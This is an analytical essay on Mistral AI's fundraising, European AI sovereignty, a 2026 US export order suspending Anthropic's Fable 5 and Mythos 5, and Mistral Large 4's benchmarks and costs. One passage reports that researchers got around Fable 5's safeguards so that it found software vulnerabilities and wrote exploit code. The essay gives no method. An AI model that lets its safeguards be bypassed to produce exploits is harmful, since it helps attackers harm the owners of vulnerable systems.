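The French telecoms company Orange compares running a Chinese model on European machines to buying a painting in China and bringing it home, according to Marchandon in *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*. The model sends no data abroad when Orange runs it on its own servers. But if a European developer's model runs on an American cloud, American authorities may be able to get the data, because the Cloud Act lets them demand it from American providers even if the servers are abroad. At a hearing in 2025, Microsoft said it "cannot guarantee" data sovereignty for French customers if Washington demands their data under the act, according to ITPro's *Microsoft pats itself on the back over European commitments*.

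Mistral AI defines sovereignty as an organisation's control in four areas: data that stay in-house, models it can control and customise, private and predictable computing power, and working systems it can control and audit. The definition does not cover who owns the supplier or who makes the chips.

Leaving ownership out of the definition of sovereignty is convenient for a company that has just sold shares to Samsung and BlackRock, but it also fits what most customers need. A bank wants its systems to keep running and its data to stay private, and a new shareholder at Mistral doesn't directly affect either. Governments have more reason to care about ownership because they plan further ahead, and a future owner could move Mistral's research abroad or stop publishing model weights.

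*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes a more demanding idea of sovereignty, in which countries control the models, the computing infrastructure and the data. The EU is far from this. It relies on non-EU countries for 70% of its cloud computing, and the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

Others define sovereignty less strictly. Cedrik Neike, who runs Siemens' digital industries business, told Marchandon that people often confuse sovereignty with autarky, or economic self-sufficiency. In *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*, Davies (2026) reports that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, defined sovereignty as still being able to act when rules change overnight. Wildberger was talking about an American order from the week before.

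### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's other models kept working.

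The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could do the same. It had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it had tested, including some from competitors.

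The legal form was unusual. American export law lets the Commerce Department write to a company and require a licence for particular exports without first publishing a general rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The firm adds that official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its powers.

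Allies got no special treatment at first. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The article lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the organisations that lost access, but also describes ENISA as still negotiating for access days earlier.

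On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the order for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security problems, contribute to standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

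The end of the order did not settle how Washington would treat later models. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI had just limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

### How Europe reacted

The European Commission said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. Politicians in several countries called for faster development of European models, but governments also tried to regain access to the American ones. President Macron used the G7 summit in Evian to discuss deploying advanced models through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around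 Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* that Austria wanted the EU to explore hosting Anthropic in Europe. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note published that month, explains why hosting in Europe would not be enough. Data centres in France might give the French government some bargaining power, but the US government could still order an American company to switch off its service there.

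Large companies reacted more calmly, partly because they had already spread their risk. Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French data company ChapsVision told Marchandon that they used a mix of American, Chinese and European models. For ChapsVision, sovereignty means having a credible replacement ready if a supplier cuts off a key service. Mistral can win business from a customer like this without replacing Anthropic or OpenAI, though a backup supplier may earn much less than the main one.

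European researchers disagreed about the remedy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could compete with models like Fable 5, and preferred to secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. The two approaches can work together, since a buyer with a usable alternative can negotiate a better contract.

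### The argument for Mistral

The sovereignty argument for choosing Mistral rests on four claims:

1. A foreign government can cut off an AI service without warning.
2. Nobody can take back a model that a customer has downloaded.
3. Mistral will keep publishing models worth downloading.
4. Mistral's foreign shareholders cannot stop it.

The June order is strong evidence for the claim about cut-offs. Arthur Mensch had warned in 2025 about American companies "having the keys" to their models, according to The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals*. Sceptics can reply that the order covered two new models for less than three weeks. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argued at the time that the short-term harm was limited because other models were good enough for most work. That was true in June,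 but Europe was lucky that few organisations had yet built essential systems on models only days old. A similar order in a few years could halt work in hospitals or factories.

France could also restrict a French service. A South Korean or American customer that uses Mistral's models in Mistral's cloud depends on French and EU law, much as Europeans depend on American law when they use Claude. Downloading the weights protects customers against restrictions by either government, and Samsung will run Mistral's models on its own servers.

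### Downloaded models and later ones

A downloaded model is a set of files, so it keeps working even if its developer goes bankrupt, changes owner or receives a government order, provided the customer has the machines and staff to run it.

The main objection is that models become outdated. A company could still run a 2026 model in 2030, but its competitors would probably have much better ones. This matters most in cybersecurity, because a defender with an old model may face attackers with new ones. Mistral also keeps some models proprietary, and customers can use those only under contracts that may not cover the end of the relationship.

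A downloaded model is still useful as a reserve. If a supplier cuts off a service overnight, a company with a working model on its own servers can carry on at lower quality while it looks for a replacement. The search may take months, and an ageing model is good enough for that long.

But this argument applies to any open-weight model. A European company gets the same protection by downloading Alibaba's Qwen, as Siemens does. Octave Klaba, head of the French cloud company OVHcloud, told Marchandon that European open models were "not impressive" and that only Chinese ones were left in open source. The second claim is overstated, since Siemens also uses an open model from Nvidia, but European buyers do have good alternatives to Mistral.

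Mistral has the advantage of combining its models with engineers, support and data centres in Europe. A government may also hesitate to use a Chinese model for sensitive work, even on its own servers, because it cannot easily check how the developer trained it.

The claim that Mistral will keep publishing good models is a forecast. Mensch conceded in June that Mistral did not yet have the best language models. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen told the Science Media Center, in a statement summarised by The Decoder, that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep releasing open weights, and he wanted several European providers. Mistral has a commercial reason to continue, because open weights distinguish it from its American competitors, but it could stop if giving models away lost it too many sales.

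### American chips

Mistral's data centres run on Nvidia chips. TechCentral.ie reports that both Microsoft and Mistral accept that full independence from American technology remains difficult.

The US government has used access to chips to put pressure on other countries before. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put western European countries in a more favoured group than much of eastern Europe, according to AI Frontiers. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule, but it showed that EU membership would not necessarily protect a country from American limits on chips.

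A chip ban would work more slowly than the June order. Mistral's installed GPUs would keep running, so its customers would notice little at first. Mistral would struggle to replace broken equipment and to buy the next generation of chips, and after a year or two its new models would probably fall further behind. Customers with downloaded models would need working chips of their own, which are also mostly American designs.

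Europe would have some means of retaliating if the United States banned chip sales to it. AI Frontiers notes that the semiconductor supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. American chip designers depend on ASML's machines and on memory from companies such as Samsung. A ban would therefore hurt the United States too, though that might not prevent one. Samsung's investment does not end Mistral's dependence on Nvidia. Samsung can make memory and could manufacture a chip that Mistral designed, but it has no ready substitute for Nvidia's processors.

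### Mistral's models on Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft has offered Mistral's models on its Azure cloud service since 2024, and the July agreement extended that offer. A customer that uses them there relies on an American company, which is subject to American law even in Europe.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argues that Europeans do not have to choose between American and European technology. He told Reuters that the partnership could combine the two and provide "continuous and assured access". Part of his case is that customers can run the models in Azure's public cloud or in their own data centres with Microsoft's Azure Local software. Azure Local can work with no outside connection, according to Quartz (2026).

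Much of the objection does not apply to the disconnected version. The US government could order Microsoft to stop supporting it, but Microsoft could not turn off a machine it cannot reach. The customer would eventually need software updates and might have trouble renewing its licence, leaving it in roughly the same position as someone with an ageing model. Smith's promise of continuous access is much weaker in the public cloud, because Microsoft would have to obey an American order just as Anthropic did.

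Smith also has a practical point, because many European organisations already run their systems on Microsoft software and would take years to move. If they use Mistral's open-weight models on Azure, they can later run the same models elsewhere, which they cannot do with Claude. The move would still take work, and a customer that has never tested it might not finish quickly in an emergency.

### What a 5% shareholder can do

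Samsung's stake is not public, but the sum in the July reports would have bought up to about 5%. A shareholder of that size can normally vote, receive the annual accounts and collect its share of any dividend. French law also lets holders of at least 5% ask a court to appoint an expert to examine a particular management decision. None of these rights would let Samsung instruct Mistral's staff.

Investors in private companies usually negotiate further rights in a shareholders' agreement:

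- A board seat gives an investor a vote on major decisions and early knowledge of them. An observer can attend and speak but cannot vote.
- A veto lets an investor block certain actions, typically a sale of the company, a new class of shares with better rights or unusually large borrowing.
- Information rights provide regular financial figures, and sometimes budgets and plans.

A veto can block a decision but not force one, so Samsung might be able to stop Mistral from selling itself to a rival chipmaker, but could not make it stop serving the French army. A veto over publishing model weights is conceivable but would be odd, since Mistral's business depends on them. Samsung could have more influence as a large customer, for example by asking Mistral's engineers to put Samsung's factories first.

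Roger Dassen of ASML is the only outside member of Mistral's Strategic Committee whom the companies have publicly identified, and ASML describes his role as advisory. Mistral's September announcement names no committee or board members and does not mention a seat for Samsung. Samsung could have board or veto rights under a private agreement, but there is no public evidence that it does.

Mistral said in September 2025 that its founders together kept majority control, according to an AFP story carried by Columbia Gorge News. This cannot mean a majority of the shares. Mistral sold stakes of about 44%, 19%, 8% and 15% in its first four rounds. If the owners from before the seed round bought no more shares, they held at most 36% after the Series C and hold at most 31% now. Those owners also included advisers, among them the former French digital minister Cédric O and two founders of the health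 insurer Alan, according to Fortune (2025).

The founders' control must therefore come from shares with extra votes or from an agreement with other investors. French law allows both in a *société par actions simplifiée*, the flexible type of company that start-ups usually choose. Mistral's Series D announcement does not repeat the claim about majority control. The founders may well have kept that control, since new investors in a popular company often accept limited voting power.

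If they have, no group of foreign shareholders can outvote them. The US government could pressure Mistral's American investors, perhaps by telling them to stop funding the company, but those investors could not order Mistral to cut off a customer.

The greater risk from foreign owners is a sale. Venture funds have to sell their shares eventually, and AFP mentioned months of rumours in 2025 that Apple might bid for Mistral. A buyer of the whole company could stop publishing weights or move the research abroad. Customers would keep the models they had already downloaded, but Europe would lose the company it expected to develop new ones.

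### French screening of foreign investment

France can block such a sale. Under French law, foreign investors need the economy minister's approval before they complete certain purchases in sensitive fields. The minister can refuse, or set conditions such as keeping research in France.

The sensitive fields include defence work and research on critical technologies, among them AI, for use in other sensitive activities. Mistral supplies the French military, so the rules almost certainly cover it. An investor from outside the EU then needs approval in any of these cases:

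- It acquires control of the company.
- It buys all or part of one of the company's lines of business.
- It passes 25% of the voting rights, alone or together with investors it is acting with. For companies listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is 10%.

France lowered the general threshold from a third to 25% in 2020 and made the 10% rule for listed companies permanent in January 2024.

Samsung's purchase was almost certainly too small to need approval. Even if it had bought the entire Series D, it would have acquired only 14.3% of Mistral. If the group's venture arm had bought every share in the Series B, which it did not, that stake would now be about 6%, bringing the total to roughly 20%, still below the 25% threshold. These percentages are based on shares, while the legal threshold is based on votes, but giving Samsung several votes per share would be hard to reconcile with the founders'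 control.

A small purchase could still fall under the rules if it came with special rights that gave Samsung control. The "decisive influence" test in EU merger law works in much the same way. An advisory seat or an ordinary veto over new share classes would not normally be enough.

The thresholds apply to each investor, or each group acting together. Foreigners could own most of Mistral without needing approval if each held a stake below the threshold and acted independently. The rule is reasonable if sovereignty means control, because scattered shareholders cannot easily direct a company, but it leaves a gap if sovereignty means ownership.

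A stock market listing would bring Mistral under the stricter 10% threshold. Johan Bergqvist, its finance chief, told Landauro and Howcroft that a listing was an option but that the company was not in discussions about one.

### The Scaleup Europe Fund

France can use screening to block a foreign buyer, but that does not give Mistral the money it needs. The Scaleup Europe Fund is meant to help provide it. According to Leprince-Ringuet, the EU launched the fund in 2025 because Europe lacks late-stage capital, the large sums companies need once they outgrow ordinary venture funds. European start-ups have often raised this money from American investors, and many have moved abroad or sold to foreign buyers.

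Only part of the fund's €5bn is public money. When the Commission presented its plans in October 2025, the prospective backers included the Danish investor Novo Holdings, the Dutch pension manager APG and the Spanish holding company CriteriaCaixa. The Commission chose a private firm, EQT, to manage the fund, which should keep politicians out of individual investment decisions. But because the Commission is also a backer, EQT will know which companies it would like the fund to support.

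The amount the fund invested in Mistral is undisclosed. If it put in a tenth of its money, or €500m, it would own about 2.4% of the company. Other public investors in the Series D included Bpifrance, Luxembourg and Belfius, a bank owned by the Belgian state.

The best argument for public investment in Mistral is that it makes the company less dependent on investors from outside Europe. Stanciuc points out that publicly backed European capital helped lead the continent's biggest private technology funding round. If a future American government discouraged investment in Mistral, a European fund that already knew the company could help replace the money. Taxpayers would also share in the profit if Mistral succeeded.

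One argument against the EU investment is that Mistral may not have needed it. The round had 23 investors, including Samsung, BlackRock and Advent, so Mistral could probably have raised the €3bn without EU money. The fund might have made more difference at a promising company with fewer offers. Hein's call for several European providers is another reason against it, because money that goes to Mistral cannot go to a competitor. The shares are also a risky purchase because they value Mistral at around 24 times the revenue it hopes to reach by December.

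The size of the fund limits both arguments. AI Frontiers puts Meta's capital spending for 2026 at $125bn, more than 20 times the whole fund. Even if the fund had invested all its money in Mistral, the company could not have matched that spending. €500m is a modest price for a small European stake, but the investment would be harder to justify as a way of protecting sovereignty, because 2.4% gives the fund no more control over Mistral than a similar stake gives Samsung.

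## Whether €3bn keeps Mistral near the frontier

The frontier of AI is the best performance any model has reached, and it moves every few months as the leading laboratories release new models. Mistral wants the Series D to keep it near the frontier, but people use that word for goals that differ greatly in difficulty. One is to match the best models, which means catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Another is to lead among open-weight models, which means beating a group of mostly Chinese developers. A third is to be good enough for a particular industrial job, such as sorting photographs of chip defects, which doesn't require leading any ranking.

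When Mistral talks about the frontier, it tends to mean the frontier of open-weight models. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) quotes Guillaume Lample, the company's chief scientist, describing its newest model as "at the frontier of open weight models". €3bn is too little to match OpenAI or Anthropic. It is probably enough to keep Mistral competitive among open-weight developers for a year or two, and many industrial customers don't need more than a competitive open-weight model.

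### How much the rivals have

| Money | Amount | Compared with the Series D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral's Series D | €3bn (about $3.5bn) | 1 |
| All five Mistral rounds | €5.8bn (about $6.7bn) | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's Series H, May 2026 | $65bn | 19 times |
| OpenAI's round, earlier in 2026 | $122bn | 35 times |
| Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 | $125bn | 36 times |

Meta spends as much every ten days or so as Mistral raised in its record round. The larger companies also have far more revenue to reinvest. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue alone was 17 times Mistral's annual target.

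The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap in research, because OpenAI and Anthropic need much of their computing power to serve far more users. But Mistral may not have the whole €3bn to spend. FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) points out that the company has not said whether existing shareholders sold shares in the round. Money paid for any such shares would go to the sellers, not to Mistral.

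### What a gigawatt costs

The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can draw, since power limits how many chips they can run. Mistral plans to build up to one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of capacity in Europe by 2030, according to its 11 August announcement, *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* that almost none of that capacity exists yet. The site at Bruyères-le-Châtel has 44 megawatts, and the interim target is 200 megawatts by the end of 2027.

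Mistral has not published a cost for the full gigawatt, but its March loan gives a minimum. It borrowed €722m to buy 13,800 GPUs, or about €52,000 per GPU (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*). At the same density as Bruyères, a gigawatt would hold about 314,000 GPUs, which would cost €16bn at that rate. The real figure must be higher, because the loan covered only part of the purchase and none of the building.

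Another estimate is €20bn per gigawatt, if Mistral's €4bn data-centre programme pays for the whole 200 megawatts. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt costs $50bn to $60bn, including the building and the power equipment. Nvidia benefits when investors expect large budgets, but Huang's figure is the only one of the three estimates that clearly covers everything, and memory has become much more expensive since he gave it.

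| Basis of the estimate | Cost of one gigawatt | What €3bn would buy outright | Left to find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPUs only, at the price implied by the March loan | €16bn | 190 megawatts | €13bn |
| The €4bn programme, if it pays for 200 megawatts | €20bn | 150 megawatts | €17bn |
| Huang's estimate, taken as $55bn | €47bn | 60 megawatts | €44bn |

So the Series D could pay for between 6% and 19% of the gigawatt, and only if Mistral spent nothing on research, staff or sales.

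The 2027 target of 200 megawatts is more realistic. In February Mistral announced a €1.2bn investment in Sweden, its first data-centre project outside France, AFP reported. That sum would buy about 60 megawatts at €20bn a gigawatt, or 25 at Huang's price. With Bruyères, Mistral would then have 70 to 105 megawatts. The rest would cost roughly €2bn to €6bn, which Mistral could plausibly cover with part of the new money and loans.

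### Who would pay for the rest

Mistral can build with other companies' money as well as its own. At Bruyères another company owns the building, and banks lent much of the money for the chips. Suppose that landlords pay for a quarter of the full gigawatt and banks lend three-quarters of the rest. These proportions are invented, but they resemble how Mistral has built so far. Mistral would then need about €4bn of its own money if a gigawatt costs €20bn, and about €9bn at Huang's price. €3bn would cover a substantial part of that, though Mistral would probably still have to sell more shares before 2030.

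The banks will want to see customers first, so Mistral has begun selling capacity before building it, in the form of European Compute Units. Companies commit money now and can spend it on Mistral's computing services once the machines are running. Customers sign up for around five years and cannot leave early, according to Stanciuc. The first five customers are ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and the French state financial institution Caisse des Dépôts.

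Stanciuc notes that ASML is also a large shareholder, so its order is weaker evidence of demand than an order from a company with no stake. Caisse des Dépôts may also have political reasons to support a French supplier. But Amadeus, Capgemini and CMA CGM are commercial buyers, and a five-year commitment without an exit is serious. Mistral has not disclosed how much any of the five customers promised to spend, and Microsoft's multibillion-dollar order for capacity may well be larger than all of their orders combined.

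Filling a gigawatt of computing capacity would take far more customers than this. In the same example, the computing equipment would cost €15bn to €35bn. If it lasts five years, Mistral would have to earn €3bn to €7bn a year to replace it, before paying for electricity, rent, interest and staff. That is about three and a half to eight times its target for annual recurring revenue at the end of 2026.

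### Mistral Large 4

Mistral launched a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026. Franzen reported that the weights would follow on the 27th, but they came out on the 29th.

The model has about one trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. It is a mixture of experts, which means that many of its parameters sit in small separate networks called experts. For each token, the model runs 4 experts selected from 128, plus one shared expert that is always on, according to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026). Maier puts the active total at 52 billion if it includes the layers that turn text into numbers and back.

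The design reduces computation but not memory use. Each token takes about 5% of the calculations a conventional model of the same size would need. But the next token may need different experts, so all trillion parameters have to stay in fast memory. At one byte per parameter, they take up about 1,000 gigabytes, which requires at least four AI processors with 288 gigabytes of memory each. A factory that wants to run Large 4 on its own premises therefore has to buy expensive hardware even if only a few engineers use it.

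LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called running costs the preview's biggest flaw. Mistral later reported that the released version used 30% fewer output tokens than the preview on one coding test. Using fewer tokens lowers the cost of each task but not the amount of memory a customer must install.

### Results against other open-weight models

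Mistral published these scores with the weights:

| Test | What the model has to do | Large 4 | Best other open-weight model in Mistral's comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Write code that a project's maintainers would accept | 19.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 19.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks through a command line | 41% | GLM-5.3, 40% |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | Several kinds of programming work | 48% | GLM-5.3, about the same |
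| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | Find, reproduce and repair security flaws | 51% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 57% |

DeepSeek and Z.ai, which develops GLM, are both Chinese. Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, but its leads of 0.4 points and one point are too small to mean much. Its efficiency is more impressive, since Large 4 matched GLM-5.3 on the Coding Agent Index with 47% fewer tokens per task.

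The coding scores also look odd. Mistral reported 49.8% for the preview on the Coding Agent Index, the plain average of three tests. The released model scored 48% overall, even though its score on one of the tests, Terminal-Bench, rose from 28% to 41%. If the index still averages the same three tests, the average score on the other two must have fallen from about 61% to about 52%. Artificial Analysis ran the earlier tests privately before it launched the public version, so a change in the testing is a more likely explanation than a worse model. Scores from before and after the release may therefore not be comparable, and that applies to the 13-point gain on Terminal-Bench too.

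Franzen raises a similar problem with DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks. Mistral's chart gave the preview 62% and GLM-5.3 61%, but the result depends on the software that connects each model to the test. The public leaderboard, which uses each model's best published set-up, differed from Mistral's chart.

Large 4 ranks lower on broader tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many developers' models, combines reasoning, knowledge and practical work in its Intelligence Index. Large 4 scores 26 at its highest reasoning setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. Maier wrote in November that this placed it tenth of the 23 models compared, and that Mistral's own documentation described it as the best Western open-weight model but behind the leading Chinese ones.

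Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that the preview scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Artificial Analysis has since changed the index, and the same preview scores 25 on the new version.

Mistral has improved a great deal since its previous flagship, Large 3, which scores 9 on the index according to Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Mistral Large 3*. Part of the jump comes from Large 4's ability to reason through a problem before answering, which Large 3 lacks.

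Mistral also says Large 4 is the best Western open model, as Nolan (2026) reported on the day of the release in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. Mistral said this before Amazon released its own open-weight model, Ergo, at the start of December, so the claim may already be out of date.

### Results against the closed models

Mistral itself published the clearest comparison of Large 4 with a leading closed model. Programmers working for Surge, a company that supplies human evaluations, compared pairs of answers to coding requests without knowing which model had written them. They preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 in 64% of cases, but preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78%. Mistral had no reason to exaggerate its own model's defeat, so the second figure is fairly trustworthy. Deutscher (*Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap*,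 2026) also found Large 4 well behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the most popular coding tests.

Cybersecurity looks like an exception. The preview scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing a real security flaw and then repairing it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task, so the result is not evidence that Large 4 is more skilled. A security team that needs this work done can still reasonably prefer Large 4.

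Several researchers have tried to measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed ones had reached earlier. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the research organisation Epoch AI puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

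These figures describe the best open-weight models, and Large 4 is not the best on general tests, so its gap is probably longer than three months. Mistral also compared Large 4 with Kimi K3, which Moonshot has since replaced with a stronger model.

### What the new money could have paid for

Large 4 is weak evidence of the effect of the Series D. Franzen says Mistral trained it over roughly two months, so training must have begun by about early August, a month before Mistral announced the round. The GPUs were already in place by then. At most, the new money could have helped in the seven weeks between the announcement and the release of the weights, for example by paying for human evaluations. Chips ordered in September are unlikely to have been running by the end of October. The first Mistral models to benefit fully from the Series D should appear in 2027.

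The final training run was also cheap compared with the round. Mistral used 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs. Running them for two months comes to about 5.6 million GPU-hours, or $28m at an assumed $5 an hour. Deutscher understands the 3,800 as units with two GPUs each, which would double the cost. Even at $56m, €3bn would pay for about 60 such runs. But Mistral has other computing expenses. Lample's team has grown from three researchers to about 300, and they need computing power for experiments that never become products.

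After the preview, Mistral gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Mistral credits this with the better Terminal-Bench result and sees "no signs of saturation". If that is right, the company can turn money into better models fairly directly by buying more computing power. But Maier rightly calls it a forecast. Mistral's competitors can also buy the same improvement with their larger budgets, so Mistral has to improve as fast as they do to hold its present position.

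### The computing landlord

FW.MEDIA argued on the day of the Series D that Mistral's business had changed. An AI laboratory hires researchers, collects data and buys computing time. An infrastructure company also has to find land, secure electricity, keep thousands of GPUs working and replace them before they are too old. FW.MEDIA writes that doing both gives Mistral a larger market but also higher costs, more competitors and greater dependence on others.

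The sums support this criticism. If Mistral fills a gigawatt, computing would bring in at least €3bn a year, and its models would have to earn several times their present revenue to remain the larger business. Mistral would also compete with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which can borrow more cheaply and buy more chips. In August Mistral added GLM-5.2, a model from its Chinese competitor Z.ai, to its platform, with more outside models to follow. When customers use GLM-5.2, Mistral is renting out machines rather than selling its own model.

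Renting out computing capacity could also slow the research it was meant to finance. Customers with five-year contracts are entitled to their capacity, so in a shortage Mistral may have to choose between serving them and training its next model.

### A business without the best model

Frenchweb.fr took a more favourable view a month later. *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) accepted that Large 4 did not match the best American systems, but saw Mistral's models, data centres and industrial customers as parts of one defensible business. Mistral's researchers run into the same problems with the machines as its computing customers, which should improve the service. Owning data centres also gives Mistral something to sell in years when its models fall behind.

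*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a September report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, offers evidence that customers can manage without the best model. Mozilla used data on how long a task takes a skilled person and how often AI models complete it. It found that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, so a closed model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. Mozilla concluded that either kind will do for tasks of less than eight hours.

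Mozilla has campaigned for open technology for decades, and its finding again concerns the best open models, not Mistral's. The underlying measure also counts a task as within reach when the model succeeds half the time, which is too unreliable for a chip factory. Still, the conclusion fits much industrial work, where a better model adds little once the existing one is reliable. Reading maintenance logs, for example, is a narrow task that changes little from year to year, and training a model on the factory's own records may help more than choosing one with higher scores on general tests.

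Chinese open-weight models are good enough for many of these jobs too, and Frenchweb.fr concedes that openness alone no longer sets Mistral apart. Mistral therefore depends on selling services around its models, and the licence for Large 4 protects part of this income. According to Maier, companies can use and modify the model freely but need a commercial agreement with Mistral to offer it as a service.

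The favourable view is more convincing for the next two years, because Mistral already has industrial customers and can probably finance 200 megawatts of capacity. It is much less certain for the full gigawatt, which would require Mistral to find customers for several billion euros' worth of computing every year. If the chip shortage has ended by 2030, those customers will be able to choose among many providers.
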